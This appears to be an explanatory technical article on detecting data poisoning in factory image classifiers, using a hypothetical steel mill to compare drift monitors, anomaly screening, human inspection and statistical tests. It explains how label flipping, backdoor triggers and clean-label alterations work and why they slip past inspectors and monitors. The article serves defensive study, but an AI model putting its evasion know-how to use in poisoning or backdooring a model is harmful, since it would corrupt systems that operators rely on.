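# Detecting Data Poisoning in Production Image Classifiers with Drift Monitoring, Anomaly Screening and Provenance Checks

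## What are data poisoning and data drift, and where could each be noticed?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. People label a large collection of example pictures, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its answers mostly match those labels. The network then applies whatever patterns it learned to new pictures. Factories use such classifiers to inspect surfaces and parts, and many keep adding pictures to the collection for as long as the production line runs.

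A classifier built this way can go wrong even if nobody changes its code. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training images or labels to change what a model learns. Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of the images a system receives, and it is usually unintended, as when a lamp ages or a mill starts rolling a different steel. Both can appear as changes in the data, so software that monitors drift may also detect some poisoning with little extra effort. Operators can also use anomaly screening, which picks out training images that look unlike the rest, and provenance records, which show where an image and its label came from and who changed them. Further checks cover the images that a model receives in use. All of these methods miss some poisoning, and how much they miss depends heavily on where the poisoned images are in the collection.

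### One image's route through a steel mill

A hypothetical steel mill has ten cameras above its rolling line. Its engineers sort pictures of the steel surface into ten classes and have collected one million training images, 10,000 for each of the 100 pairings of a camera with a class. Someone has poisoned 500 of the images from camera 7 that are labeled "scratches". The poison rate, meaning the share of poisoned images in a given set, is 0.05% across the whole collection but 5% within that group. The poisoning is therefore much easier to detect by checking each group separately than by checking all one million images together.

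The groups are equal only for convenience, since a real mill photographs far more sound steel than damaged steel. The class names, however, can come from real data. *A Steel Surface Defect Detection Method Based on Lightweight Convolution Optimization* (2025) uses a Northeastern University dataset with 300 images of each of six defect types: crazing (a web of fine cracks), inclusions, patches, pitted surface, rolled-in scale and scratches. A million images is far more than the public steel collections contain. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) lists 1,800 images for the Northeastern set and 12,572 for the set that the Russian steelmaker Severstal put online in 2018.

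Camera 7 photographs a strip, and the plant network carries the file to a storage server along with the time and the camera's number. Some days later, someone on the mill's staff or at a labelling contractor labels the picture. A script copies the labelled image into the training set. Every few months, the engineers retrain the classifier on the enlarged set, test it on images kept out of training, and install the new version on the line. The new version classifies fresh pictures from camera 7, the server stores those too, and the process repeats.

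People with different access could interfere at different points. A worker on the shop floor could alter what the camera photographs, and someone in the IT department could alter files on the server. An outsider would have to break in first or get images into a source the mill collects from, such as a public download. A labelling contractor could change the labels but not the images.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, groups the opportunities for attack by what the victim takes from others. Some victims collect training data from outside and train a model from scratch, some download a ready-made network and adapt it with collected data, and some give the whole training job to a third party. In the last two cases, a supplier could deliver a network that already contains a hidden rule, and inspecting the mill's own images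 would not reveal it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, treats direct tampering with a model as a separate category, model poisoning. It reserves "data poisoning" for cases where an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

Periodic retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to poison the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this problem in software that detects cyberattacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift in its signals. An attacker who plants misleading signals at that stage can cause the detector to miss a real attack later. The mill retrains for much the same reason and faces a similar risk.

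Intake monitoring checks images and labels before they join the training set, which in the mill means between the labeller and the script. Live-input monitoring checks the images that the deployed model has to classify. Because the mill reuses its production pictures for training, an image altered at the camera would go through both points, first as a live input without a label and later at intake with one. If the mill catches the image at intake, it only has to discard that picture, but after retraining it may also have to replace the model and reconsider the grades that model gave to steel in the meantime.

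### What each kind of poisoning changes

Label poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call label flipping, changes only the labels. In the mill, 500 pictures of inclusions would be labelled "scratches", with their pixels unchanged. The effect on accuracy depends on how widely the attacker spreads the false labels. Ruining a classifier's overall accuracy may require poisoning a large percentage of the data, according to the same taxonomy, and the damage then usually shows in the ordinary performance figures.

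Poison concentrated in one group is harder to detect from overall accuracy. If the model came to misread a tenth of the pictures in one of the 100 equal groups, overall accuracy would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which engineers would probably attribute to chance. Even that drop might not appear if the test images come from the same store as the training images, because some of them carry the same false labels and the model is marked correct when it repeats the error.

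Poisoning aimed at one slice of the data is called subpopulation poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues report that the number of poisoned images needed is proportional to the size of the slice, and they cite an impossibility result for defences against it. This puts the mill at a disadvantage, because the attacker's effort scales with a group of 10,000 images, while an inspector who does not know which group was targeted has to check a million.

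A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give a chosen answer when a particular feature, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a small patch in the picture or a physical object; researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In the best-known form, the poisoned training images contain the trigger and carry a changed label, so the model learns to associate the two. It still handles pictures without the trigger as before. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes an early demonstration in which a few altered images gave the attacker near-perfect success while accuracy on clean images stayed essentially the same. Measuring accuracy on ordinary images, however carefully, is therefore close to useless for detecting a backdoor.

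Such a backdoor does leave other evidence. At intake, the 500 pictures would share a feature that the other 9,500 in their group lack, and their labels would not match the steel. In use, the rule has no effect until the model receives a picture containing the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data a model later receives. Monitoring live inputs could therefore catch a backdoor, but not plain label poisoning, where the pictures that the model misreads are normal.

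Clean-label poisoning alters images slightly and leaves their labels correct to a human eye. The 500 pictures would show real scratches under the label "scratches", so a reviewer comparing pictures with labels would find nothing wrong. Some clean-label attacks install a backdoor and others change the model's answer on a few chosen pictures. Ordinary accuracy would barely move in either case. A few attacks aim to lower accuracy overall, which would be noticeable. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images than backdoors that use wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues still consider clean-label poisoning the more realistic threat, because whoever can get images into a collection often has no control over how other people label them. This is the case at a mill whose own staff label pictures from outside.

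### What drift changes

Here, x is an image and y is its correct label. Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of the images. A new lamp over camera 7 causes it overnight by making every picture from that camera brighter. A worn lens causes it over months, as the pictures lose sharpness too slowly to notice from week to week. A new steel grade causes it by changing the surface texture in the pictures, even though the cameras are working correctly.

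Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between images and their correct labels. Suppose a customer tightens its tolerances, so that shallow pits that passed last year now count as defects. The images have not changed, but those showing such pits need a different label. A new steel grade can cause both kinds of drift at once if a dark streak that was harmless scale on the old steel is likely to be a crack on the new one.

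The same notation can describe poisoning. Label poisoning of images already in the collection leaves P(x) unchanged but corrupts P(y | x) in the training set, so a monitor that compares images without regard to their labels cannot detect it. A monitor that first groups the images by label could detect it, because the "scratches" group from camera 7 now contains 500 images of something else. Triggers and clean-label alterations do change x, but only in one image out of every 2,000 and perhaps very slightly, whereas the lamp changes every image from one of ten cameras. Ordinary drift will usually be far larger than the poisoning an operator hopes to find with the same monitor.

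### Embeddings and error rates

Most of these checks work on an embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image. Few compare images pixel by pixel, because a scratch that moves two centimetres to the left changes thousands of pixels but is still the same kind of defect. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose a network used only three and represented one scratch as (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), another scratch as (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) and a pit as (0.1, 0.9, 0.3). The straight-line distance between the two scratches is about 0.14, and the distance from the first scratch to the pit is about 1.14. Images that the network treats alike lie close together, so a picture of an inclusion labelled "scratches" may lie visibly apart from the others with that label. This happens only if the network represents the relevant difference, and a network trained for one purpose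 can discard details that matter for another.

A check's detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. The affected group in the mill has 500 poisoned and 9,500 clean images. If a check flags 400 of the poisoned images and 95 of the clean ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%. About four in five of the 495 flagged images are then poisoned.

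When the same check is run on the whole collection, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, it still flags 400 poisoned pictures. But it also flags 1% of the 999,500 clean ones, which is 9,995 false alarms, so only about one flagged picture in 26 is poisoned. This share is lower because poisoned pictures are rarer in the whole collection, not because the check has become worse. Published detection results often give the two rates without the poison rate an operator would face, and without that the operator can't work out how many clean pictures somebody will have to open for each poisoned one.

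### An experiment on steel

Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and VTT, Finland's technical research centre, tested data poisoning on steel inspection in *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026). They trained a popular object-detection model on images from industrial steel production and poisoned the training data in two ways, through the images and through the labels. Their attacks aimed to make the model misjudge how critical a defect is, estimate its size wrongly, or miss it altogether.

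Label poisoning could lead to significant errors in both the size and the criticality of defects when less than 12% of the training data was compromised. Image poisoning had little effect on inspection accuracy, even when more than half of the samples in a class were poisoned.

For a mill, this is a reason to guard the labelling step at least as closely as the image files. It would be rash to conclude much more, because the model was an object detector, which draws a box around each defect and names it, whereas a classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. Someone who alters a detector's labels can presumably distort size directly by changing the boxes, which a plain classifier doesn't have. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences that work for whole-image classification do not automatically work for detectors, and there is no obvious reason to expect findings about attacks on detectors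 to apply any more reliably to classifiers.

The first percentage is also a share of all the training data, while the second is a share of one class. In a set with six equal classes, half of one class is only about 8% of the whole, so the image poisoning may have affected a smaller share of the data than the percentage suggests. The result also seems at odds with backdoor research, where a few altered images can be enough. Part of the difference may come from measuring accuracy. A backdoor can succeed almost every time its trigger appears without changing ordinary accuracy, so little effect on accuracy does not rule one out.

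The steel experiment also doesn't show whether 500 poisoned images would hurt the mill. Serious errors appeared in the experiment when about 12% of the images were poisoned, which would be 120,000 images in the mill's collection. If harm depends on the poisoned share of the whole collection, 500 is trivial. But the work on subpopulation poisoning suggests that harm depends on the share within the group, which here is 5%, not far below the level in the experiment.

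### The record of real cases

Documented poisoning of working systems is rare, and very little of it involves images. Vassilev and colleagues list three cases, none of them a vision system. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within a day, after users taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which then misclassified that family. All three systems kept updating themselves on material that strangers could submit.

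Cinà and colleagues describe a closer case, in which extremists reportedly attached an antisemitic description to pictures of portable ovens on wheels to corrupt Google's image search. This is loosely a form of label poisoning, but a search engine that matches pictures to the words people attach to them is very different from a classifier that grades steel on a private network. The survey's source for the episode is also a news item rather than a technical investigation. Neither work records a poisoned inspection system in a factory.

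Whether the short list of known cases means that attacks are rare is a matter of judgement. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. A mill that takes its pictures from its own cameras gives outsiders less of that control than a public chatbot does, which would explain a low number of attacks. Cinà and colleagues cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest worry about deploying machine learning, but that worry doesn't show that attacks have happened. Still, the short list is a poor basis for inferring safety, because the known cases were conspicuous ones, such as Tay's public failure. A manufacturer that found false labels in its training set would have little reason to publish the fact, and one whose classifier contains a backdoor that has not yet been triggered would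 probably not know about it.

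## Why do people miss poisoned images in a large unsorted collection?

People inspecting a large training set miss poisoned images because there are too many pictures to open, some alterations are too slight to see, and any large collection already contains mislabelled, duplicated and odd pictures that nobody planted. Hiring more inspectors means more pictures get opened, but the inspectors still miss alterations that nobody can see. If nobody has sorted the collection by class, source or date, inspectors also have nothing to compare a picture with.

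### What inspectors catch when they open every image

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how well people find poisoned images before presenting a program that picks out a clean subset of a poisoned collection. They used CIFAR-10, a research collection of photographs only 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, dogs and airplanes. They made 16 sets of 1,000 images from it and poisoned 100 images in each set, using a different published method for each set. One method changed only the labels, five changed only the images, and ten changed both.

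Forty-eight experts from three data-labelling companies inspected the sets, with three experts assigned to each. Each expert saw only one set, so that experience with one kind of poisoning could not affect judgements of another. A web page showed each picture with its label, and the expert had to decide whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

The experts missed 8.33% of the poisoned images when only the labels had changed, 10.8% when both image and label had changed, and over 86% when only the image had changed. They also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images, or about 82 of the 900 in each set. On image-only poisoning, they did little better than someone who flagged every tenth picture without looking, who would miss 90% of the poison. Most of the automatic methods that Zeng and colleagues tried did better than the experts on image-only poisoning but far worse when only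 the labels had changed.

These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The label-only result comes from one set and three experts. All the pictures came from one collection, and their tiny size probably explains some of the false alarms. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of image resolution to later work. A steel mill's pictures would show more detail, but telling an inclusion from a scratch takes more training than telling a cat from a truck, so mill staff could do better or worse than the experts.

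The experiment also had a much higher poison rate, with one image in ten poisoned, 200 times the rate in the mill's whole collection. Rarity affects how people search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% only because targets became rarer. The usual explanation is that searchers start to demand more evidence before they report a target, and may also give up sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most misses to drifting attention, which is a concern for anyone planning to inspect steel images for weeks.

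The mill's inspectors would not necessarily miss more than the experts did, and might instead raise more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted pictures one at a time without being told whether they were right. When targets were rare in these experiments, people could begin to count more borderline pictures as targets. Checking for poison resembles that task because nobody can tell the inspector afterwards which pictures were poisoned. None of these experiments used poisoned images, and the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues covers targets that appear in at least 1% of trials, whereas the mill's rate is 0.05%.

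### Alterations that people cannot see

Other researchers have tested people on altered images under easier conditions. *WaNet* (2021) describes a test with traffic signs in which 40 people first learned how each attack changes a picture, then judged 50 pictures per attack, half of them altered. They got at most 7.7% of answers wrong for the older attacks, but missed 38.6% of the pictures altered by the paper's own subtler method.

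*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) reports a similar test, again with 40 briefed participants and half the pictures poisoned. Participants were wrong 1–2% of the time for two older attacks and about 35% of the time for two subtler ones. When the trigger was an ordinary object that suited the scene, they had to tell pictures with an inserted object from pictures that had always contained the same object. They were wrong 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

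A mill's inspector would not know whether any images had been altered or what kind of alteration to look for. The participants in the traffic-sign test had a further advantage, because the set contained the clean original of every altered picture. This may partly explain why they missed 38.6% while the labelling experts missed over 86%, though the two studies mostly used different alterations. The results of both briefed tests also deserve some discounting, because each comes from a paper that proposes a new attack, and its case is stronger if people appear unable to see the alterations.

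Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that some poisoning attacks are easier to see than their inventors claimed. They re-ran several attacks that the original papers described as clean-label, and some visibly damaged the images. One made a cat unrecognisable, and another covered an airplane in heavy noise. When the researchers limited the change in any pixel to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, every attack succeeded less often. An attacker who expects somebody to look at the images may therefore have to accept a weaker attack.

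This doesn't contradict the result with the 48 experts, because the five image-only methods in that later study did not include the two attacks whose visible damage Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate. Clean-label poisoning ranges from easy to nearly impossible to see, so it would be a mistake to skip inspection on the assumption that it is invisible by definition. But people will miss even obvious damage if they don't open the affected file.

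### How many images would somebody have to open?

Suppose an engineer at the mill opens pictures at random. If a share p of the collection is poisoned, each picture is clean with probability 1 − p, and n pictures are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned picture is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the mill, p is 500 in a million, or 0.0005, so a random sample of 1,000 pictures has a 39% chance of containing at least one poisoned picture. But if the engineer recognises only 14% of poisoned pictures, as people did in the image-only tests, the share of pictures that are both poisoned and recognisable is 0.00007, and the chance of finding at least one in the sample falls to about 7%.

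The same formula gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned picture. At that size, the chance of finding none, (1 − p)^n, is 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. An inspector who recognised every poisoned picture would need to check about 3/0.0005, or 6,000, pictures. One who recognised 14% of them would need to check about 42,800 and would wrongly flag about 3,900 clean ones.

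The table uses the recognition rates from the test with 48 experts, and their average false-positive rate of 9.13% for every kind of poisoning.

| What the poisoning changed | Share recognised | Chance of a find in 1,000 images | Images for a 95% chance | Clean images flagged on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.67% | 37% | 6,500 | 600 |
| Images and labels | 89.2% | 36% | 6,700 | 610 |
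| Images only | 14% | 7% | 42,800 | 3,900 |

A "find" in the bottom row is very weak evidence of poisoning. Among 42,800 random pictures, about 21 are poisoned, and the inspector flags about three of those along with 3,900 clean ones. A flagged picture therefore has roughly a 1 in 1,300 chance of being poisoned, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a picture nobody has looked at. The inspector would very probably have flagged at least one poisoned picture but would not know which of the flagged pictures were poisoned.

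Opening all the pictures in a collection of one million, at an assumed five seconds each, would take one person nearly 1,400 hours, or about 40 weeks of full-time work. The inspector would flag about 91,000 clean pictures, and rechecking them at a minute each would take another 1,500 hours. About 42 of the 500 poisoned pictures would still be in the collection at the end if the poisoning had changed only the labels, and about 430 if it had changed only the images. A mill might do this once, but it keeps adding pictures and would need to check those too. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that proper vetting is often infeasible for collections of many millions taken from the web.

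### Ordinary mistakes as cover

A picture of an inclusion labelled "scratches" may be an honest mistake rather than poisoning, because labellers get tired and two competent people can disagree about a shallow mark. If we assume that 1% of the mill's labels are wrong through honest error, the collection holds about 10,000 honest mistakes alongside 500 poisoned labels, and only one wrong label in 21 is deliberate. A sensible engineer who came across a wrong label would correct it and carry on. If the label was poisoned, this would remove it but give the engineer no reason to look for the other 499.

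Odd-looking pictures also make altered images harder to spot. A mill's server probably holds duplicates and pictures with blur, reflections or water on the lens. A faint mark on one picture looks like dirt, and a slightly changed copy looks like one more duplicate. Huo, Schmies and colleagues, in *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, showed in steel weld inspection that ordinary factory effects such as lighting can serve as triggers.

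It is hard to say how much a collection's irregularity helps to hide poisoned images in practice. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, write that ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, is so irregular that an engineer inspecting it by hand would probably miss a manipulation, but they know of no study that has tested this directly. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, write that training pictures from an image generator contain unavoidable flaws, which make a planted alteration harder to identify. A mill with few examples of a rare defect might well add generated pictures, and its staff would then have more harmless flaws to rule out when looking for poisoned images.

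### What an inspector loses when nobody has sorted the images

The 500 poisoned pictures in the mill may share a feature, but an inspector would have to see at least two of them to notice it. A random sample of 1,000 pictures has a 9% chance of including at least two, and they would probably be hundreds of pictures apart. By contrast, a sample of 1,000 pictures labelled "scratches" from camera 7 would contain about 50 poisoned ones.

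Different ways of sorting allow different comparisons. Grouping by class puts a supposed scratch next to other scratches. If the pictures in a group also come from one camera, they share a lens and a lamp, so an unusual bright patch stands out more than it would among pictures from ten cameras. Sorting by date can reveal that a run of strange pictures arrived in the same week. The mill's files start out with a camera number and a time, but these don't help if the script that builds the training set drops them or nobody sorts by them.

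Sorting also makes poisoned labels easier to distinguish from honest mistakes. With the assumed 1% error rate, the group from camera 7 labelled "scratches" would contain about 95 honest errors and 500 poisoned labels. Nearly 6% of its labels would be wrong, compared with 1% elsewhere, and five out of six of the wrong ones would be deliberate. The poisoned labels would also all be wrong in the same way, with inclusions labelled as scratches. The 48 experts could not use such a pattern because Zeng and colleagues tested only randomly changed labels. They reasoned that people judge each picture separately and would find labels changed in one direction just as hard to detect. That is reasonable for people who see one picture at a time, but not for someone who sees a whole sorted group at once.

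Sorting the pictures into groups lets inspectors compare the groups, but it doesn't reduce the number of pictures somebody has to open. If 5% of one group is poisoned, inspectors need to check 60 pictures from that group by the rule of three, but the mill doesn't know which group it is, and 60 from each of 100 groups is 6,000 again. To compare the groups, suppose inspectors check 400 pictures from each, 40,000 in all, with the same error rates as the experts. They would flag about 37 pictures in an ordinary group, give or take six. In the poisoned group they would flag about 53 if the labels were false, enough to make somebody look again. If only the images had changed, they would flag about 38, and nobody would notice. Even detecting the false labels this way assumes that false alarms are equally common in every group, but some defects are harder to recognise than others.

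### Getting more from the same hours

Inspectors can compare pictures faster if they see many at once. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a program that splits the pictures of one class into groups and shows each group as a mosaic of thumbnails and as a single average image. In the example with handwritten digits, a quick look showed that one group labelled "0" contained real zeros and another contained nines. The nines were plainly mislabelled, though, and shrinking pictures to thumbnails would tend to hide a faint alteration. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (2023) presents a prototype in which people sort cards, each showing an image and information about it, into poisoned and benign. It reports no results, so it is unclear whether the extra information helps.

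A mill can also test its own inspectors by planting pictures whose status it knows. Airports do this with baggage screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. Adding trials with a known target, and telling the students afterwards whether they had found it, improved their detection of the real targets. In another experiment, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. An engineer can easily plant realistic false labels by relabelling a few pictures and restoring the original labels afterwards. The share of these that inspectors catch would be a better guide for the mill than a figure from tiny photographs of cats. Faint alterations are harder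 to imitate because the engineer would have to guess what to plant.

A second person is probably most useful for labelling the picture again without seeing the first label. Every picture needs an answer, so the second labeller doesn't have to suspect anything or watch for a rare event. If the two labels differ, the picture goes to somebody more senior. If a contractor supplied the first label, the second should come from someone outside that firm.

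A second inspector can also reduce false alarms. Suppose two inspectors each catch 91.67% of the false labels and wrongly flag 9.13% of the clean pictures, and the mill acts only when both flag the same picture. If their errors were independent, they would catch 84% of the false labels and wrongly flag 0.8% of the clean pictures. Over the whole collection, false alarms would fall from 91,000 to about 8,300. The real improvement would be smaller, because a blurred picture confuses both inspectors.

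Becker and colleagues report that pairs of searchers missed fewer rare targets than single searchers in some studies but not in others. In one of the studies that found no such reduction, described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the two searchers worked together, so their judgements were not independent. Separate labelling avoids that problem, but it can only expose wrong labels, so it does nothing against clean-label poisoning.

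## How does a drift monitor for images work?

A drift monitor compares a batch of older images, the reference window, with a batch of newer ones, the current window. It raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't need labels, so engineers can run it on images as soon as a camera delivers them.

At the mill, the reference window might be 1,000 pictures that camera 7 took in a month when the line ran normally. The current window is the latest 1,000 pictures from the same camera. A program turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and a two-sample test checks whether the two sets of lists could come from the same distribution. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. An engineer sets a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. The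 next day, the program repeats the comparison with a new current window.

### Turning pictures into short lists of numbers

An image is already a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, but these raw values are a poor input for a drift monitor. They change whenever a scratch moves, and there are too many of them. Even a 32-by-32-pixel color image has 3,072 values, and an image of a steel strip has far more. If engineers test each value separately, they have thousands of chances of a false positive, so they must require very strong evidence from each test. Testing all the values together doesn't solve the problem, because the usual tests lose power as the number of values grows. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of shortening the list, and many later studies build on it.

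The simplest drift monitors compute a few statistics for each picture, such as average brightness, contrast and sharpness. An engineer can interpret these statistics. If only brightness has changed, for example, the lamp is the most likely cause. But a small mark in one corner barely affects any of them.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the reference pictures vary most and describes each picture by its position along those directions. In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, 32 numbers per picture kept about 80% of the variation in CIFAR-10. A monitor cannot detect a change that lies entirely in the discarded directions. An autoencoder does a similar job with a neural network that learns to compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. The monitor uses only the code.

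Black-box shift detection uses the outputs of the classifier already in service, so nobody has to look inside the network or train another one. The mill's classifier gives each picture ten probabilities, one per class, and these become the list. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, shortened the list to one number, the classifier's confidence in the class it chose. They left one class out of the training data and then mixed pictures of that class into the new data. In one example with photographs, the confidence values hardly changed when these pictures made up 4% of the new data, and the monitor detected drift from 7% upwards.

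A mill that bought its classifier might not have access to the network's embeddings, but it could compute embeddings with another network, trained by someone else on a large general collection of images. *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models* (Piano, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) compares such embeddings with the monitored network's own. It reports the AUC, here the probability that a window with drift gets a higher drift score than a window without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one test, a tenth of the pictures in each window with drift were handwritten digits in color instead of gray. The AUC was 1.000 with the monitored network's own embeddings and 0.590 with those of a network pretrained on CIFAR-10.

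The result reversed when the drift came from new background pictures on invoices. With a tenth of the invoices affected, the monitored network's own embeddings gave an AUC of 0.503, against 0.752 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. The backgrounds had little effect on the monitored network's outputs, and Piano and colleagues suggest that the network had largely filtered them out of its embeddings too.

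General-purpose networks also differ in how well they detect changes in images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports how well several of them separate foggy street scenes from clear ones, one picture at a time. With the same scoring method and the same fog, a version of CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, reached 0.81 on a similar 0.5-to-1 scale, while a version of DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, reached 0.59. A mill would therefore have to test any candidate on its own steel, for instance by dimming a lamp and checking whether the monitor reacts.

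### One Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by hand

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time. Suppose the engineer records the average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, of six pictures before a lamp change and six after it:

- Before: 118, 120, 121, 123, 124, 129
- After: 126, 128, 131, 132, 134, 137

For each brightness level, the test calculates the share of each window at or below that level and keeps the largest gap between the two shares.

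| Brightness level | Share before | Share after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 3/6 | 0/6 | 3/6 |
| 124 | 5/6 | 0/6 | 5/6 |
| 128 | 5/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| 129 | 6/6 | 2/6 | 4/6 |
| 132 | 6/6 | 4/6 | 2/6 |

The largest gap is 5/6, at a brightness of 124. If the new lamp made no difference, every set of six values from the twelve was equally likely to be the "before" set. There are 924 such sets, and 24 of them produce a gap of 5/6 or more. The p-value is 24/924, or 0.026, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 raises an alarm.

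If the engineer also tests contrast and sharpness, there are three chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/3, or about 0.017. At that threshold, the lamp change no longer triggers an alarm on the same pictures. With twelve pictures in each window and the same gap, the p-value would be about 0.0002, low enough to trigger the alarm. With 1,000 in each, a gap of only 0.06 is enough at a threshold of 0.05. Testing the classifier's ten outputs lowers the corrected threshold to 0.005 and raises the necessary gap to about 0.08.

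The same correction for 3,072 pixel values would lower the threshold for each to about 0.000016.

### Tests for whole lists, classes and batches

Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers relate to each other. For example, brightness and contrast might each keep the same distribution but stop rising and falling together. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested this with artificial, non-image data in which the relation between features and labels changed. They included the label as one more number in each list. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests missed the change completely in two of the five families of data, while joint tests detected it in all five. The mill's pictures already have labels at intake, so the mill could include the label in its tests too.

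Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a joint test. It first scores the similarity of two lists x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, the two scratches with embeddings (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.98. The first scratch and the pit at (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) have a similarity of 0.28. The test then combines three averages:

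MMD² = (average similarity within the reference window) + (average similarity within the current window) − 2 × (average similarity between the windows).

If both windows come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The result rises when pictures resemble others in their own window more than pictures in the other window. To get a p-value, the program shuffles the pictures between the windows many times and counts how often the shuffled windows produce an MMD at least as large as the original windows did.

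The amount of computation grows with the square of the window size. Comparing two windows of 1,000 pictures each takes about two million similarity scores, and Rabanser and colleagues stopped at that size. Faster approximations now exist. Pullu and colleagues used one on batches of about 2.75 million rows from an online retailer.

A chi-squared test uses only the classes the classifier predicts. Suppose it labeled 100 of 1,000 reference pictures "scratches" and 140 of 1,000 new ones. If nothing had changed, the best estimate would be 120 in each set. The test squares each difference from the expected count, divides by that count and adds up the results. For "scratches" against all other classes combined, this gives 7.6 and a p-value of about 0.006. The test is easy to explain to a plant manager, but it misses any change that doesn't affect the predicted classes, and a run of bad steel would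 trigger it even without poisoning.

The engineer can also train a second classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. It trains on half of the pictures from each window, then predicts which window each remaining picture came from. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time, so 550 correct answers out of 1,000 would be strong evidence of drift. Rabanser and colleagues found this method weak with 100 or fewer new images, but better with more. It also ranks the pictures by how confidently it classifies them as new, so somebody can open the top twenty and see what is different.

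### What "Failing Loudly" found

Rabanser and colleagues tested these combinations on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. They altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the new images, or removed that share of one class, and gave the monitor between 10 and 10,000 images. The alterations included added noise, rotation, shifting, zooming and changes designed to fool a classifier. They ran each test on five random splits of the data, with a threshold of 0.05.

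Black-box shift detection with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did best overall. With 1,000 images, it detected 70% of the shifts, averaged over all three shares, compared with 54% for the same tests on raw pixels. MMD worked best with the codes of an untrained autoencoder. The table gives the percentage of shifts that each of these two methods detected.

| New images | Classifier outputs, 10% shifted | Classifier outputs, 50% shifted | Classifier outputs, 100% shifted | MMD, 10% shifted |
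|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% | not run |

Two of the ten kinds of shift inflate the average detection rate at 10%, because they combined several changes and the 10% applied to only one of them. In one, half of the images also had a moderate rotation, translation or zoom, and in the other, every new image came from a single class. With 1,000 images or more, the monitor detected both combinations every time. Without them, the average at 10% falls from 54% to about 43% with 1,000 images and from 66% to about 58% with 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods which look for individual outliers might work better when so few images change.

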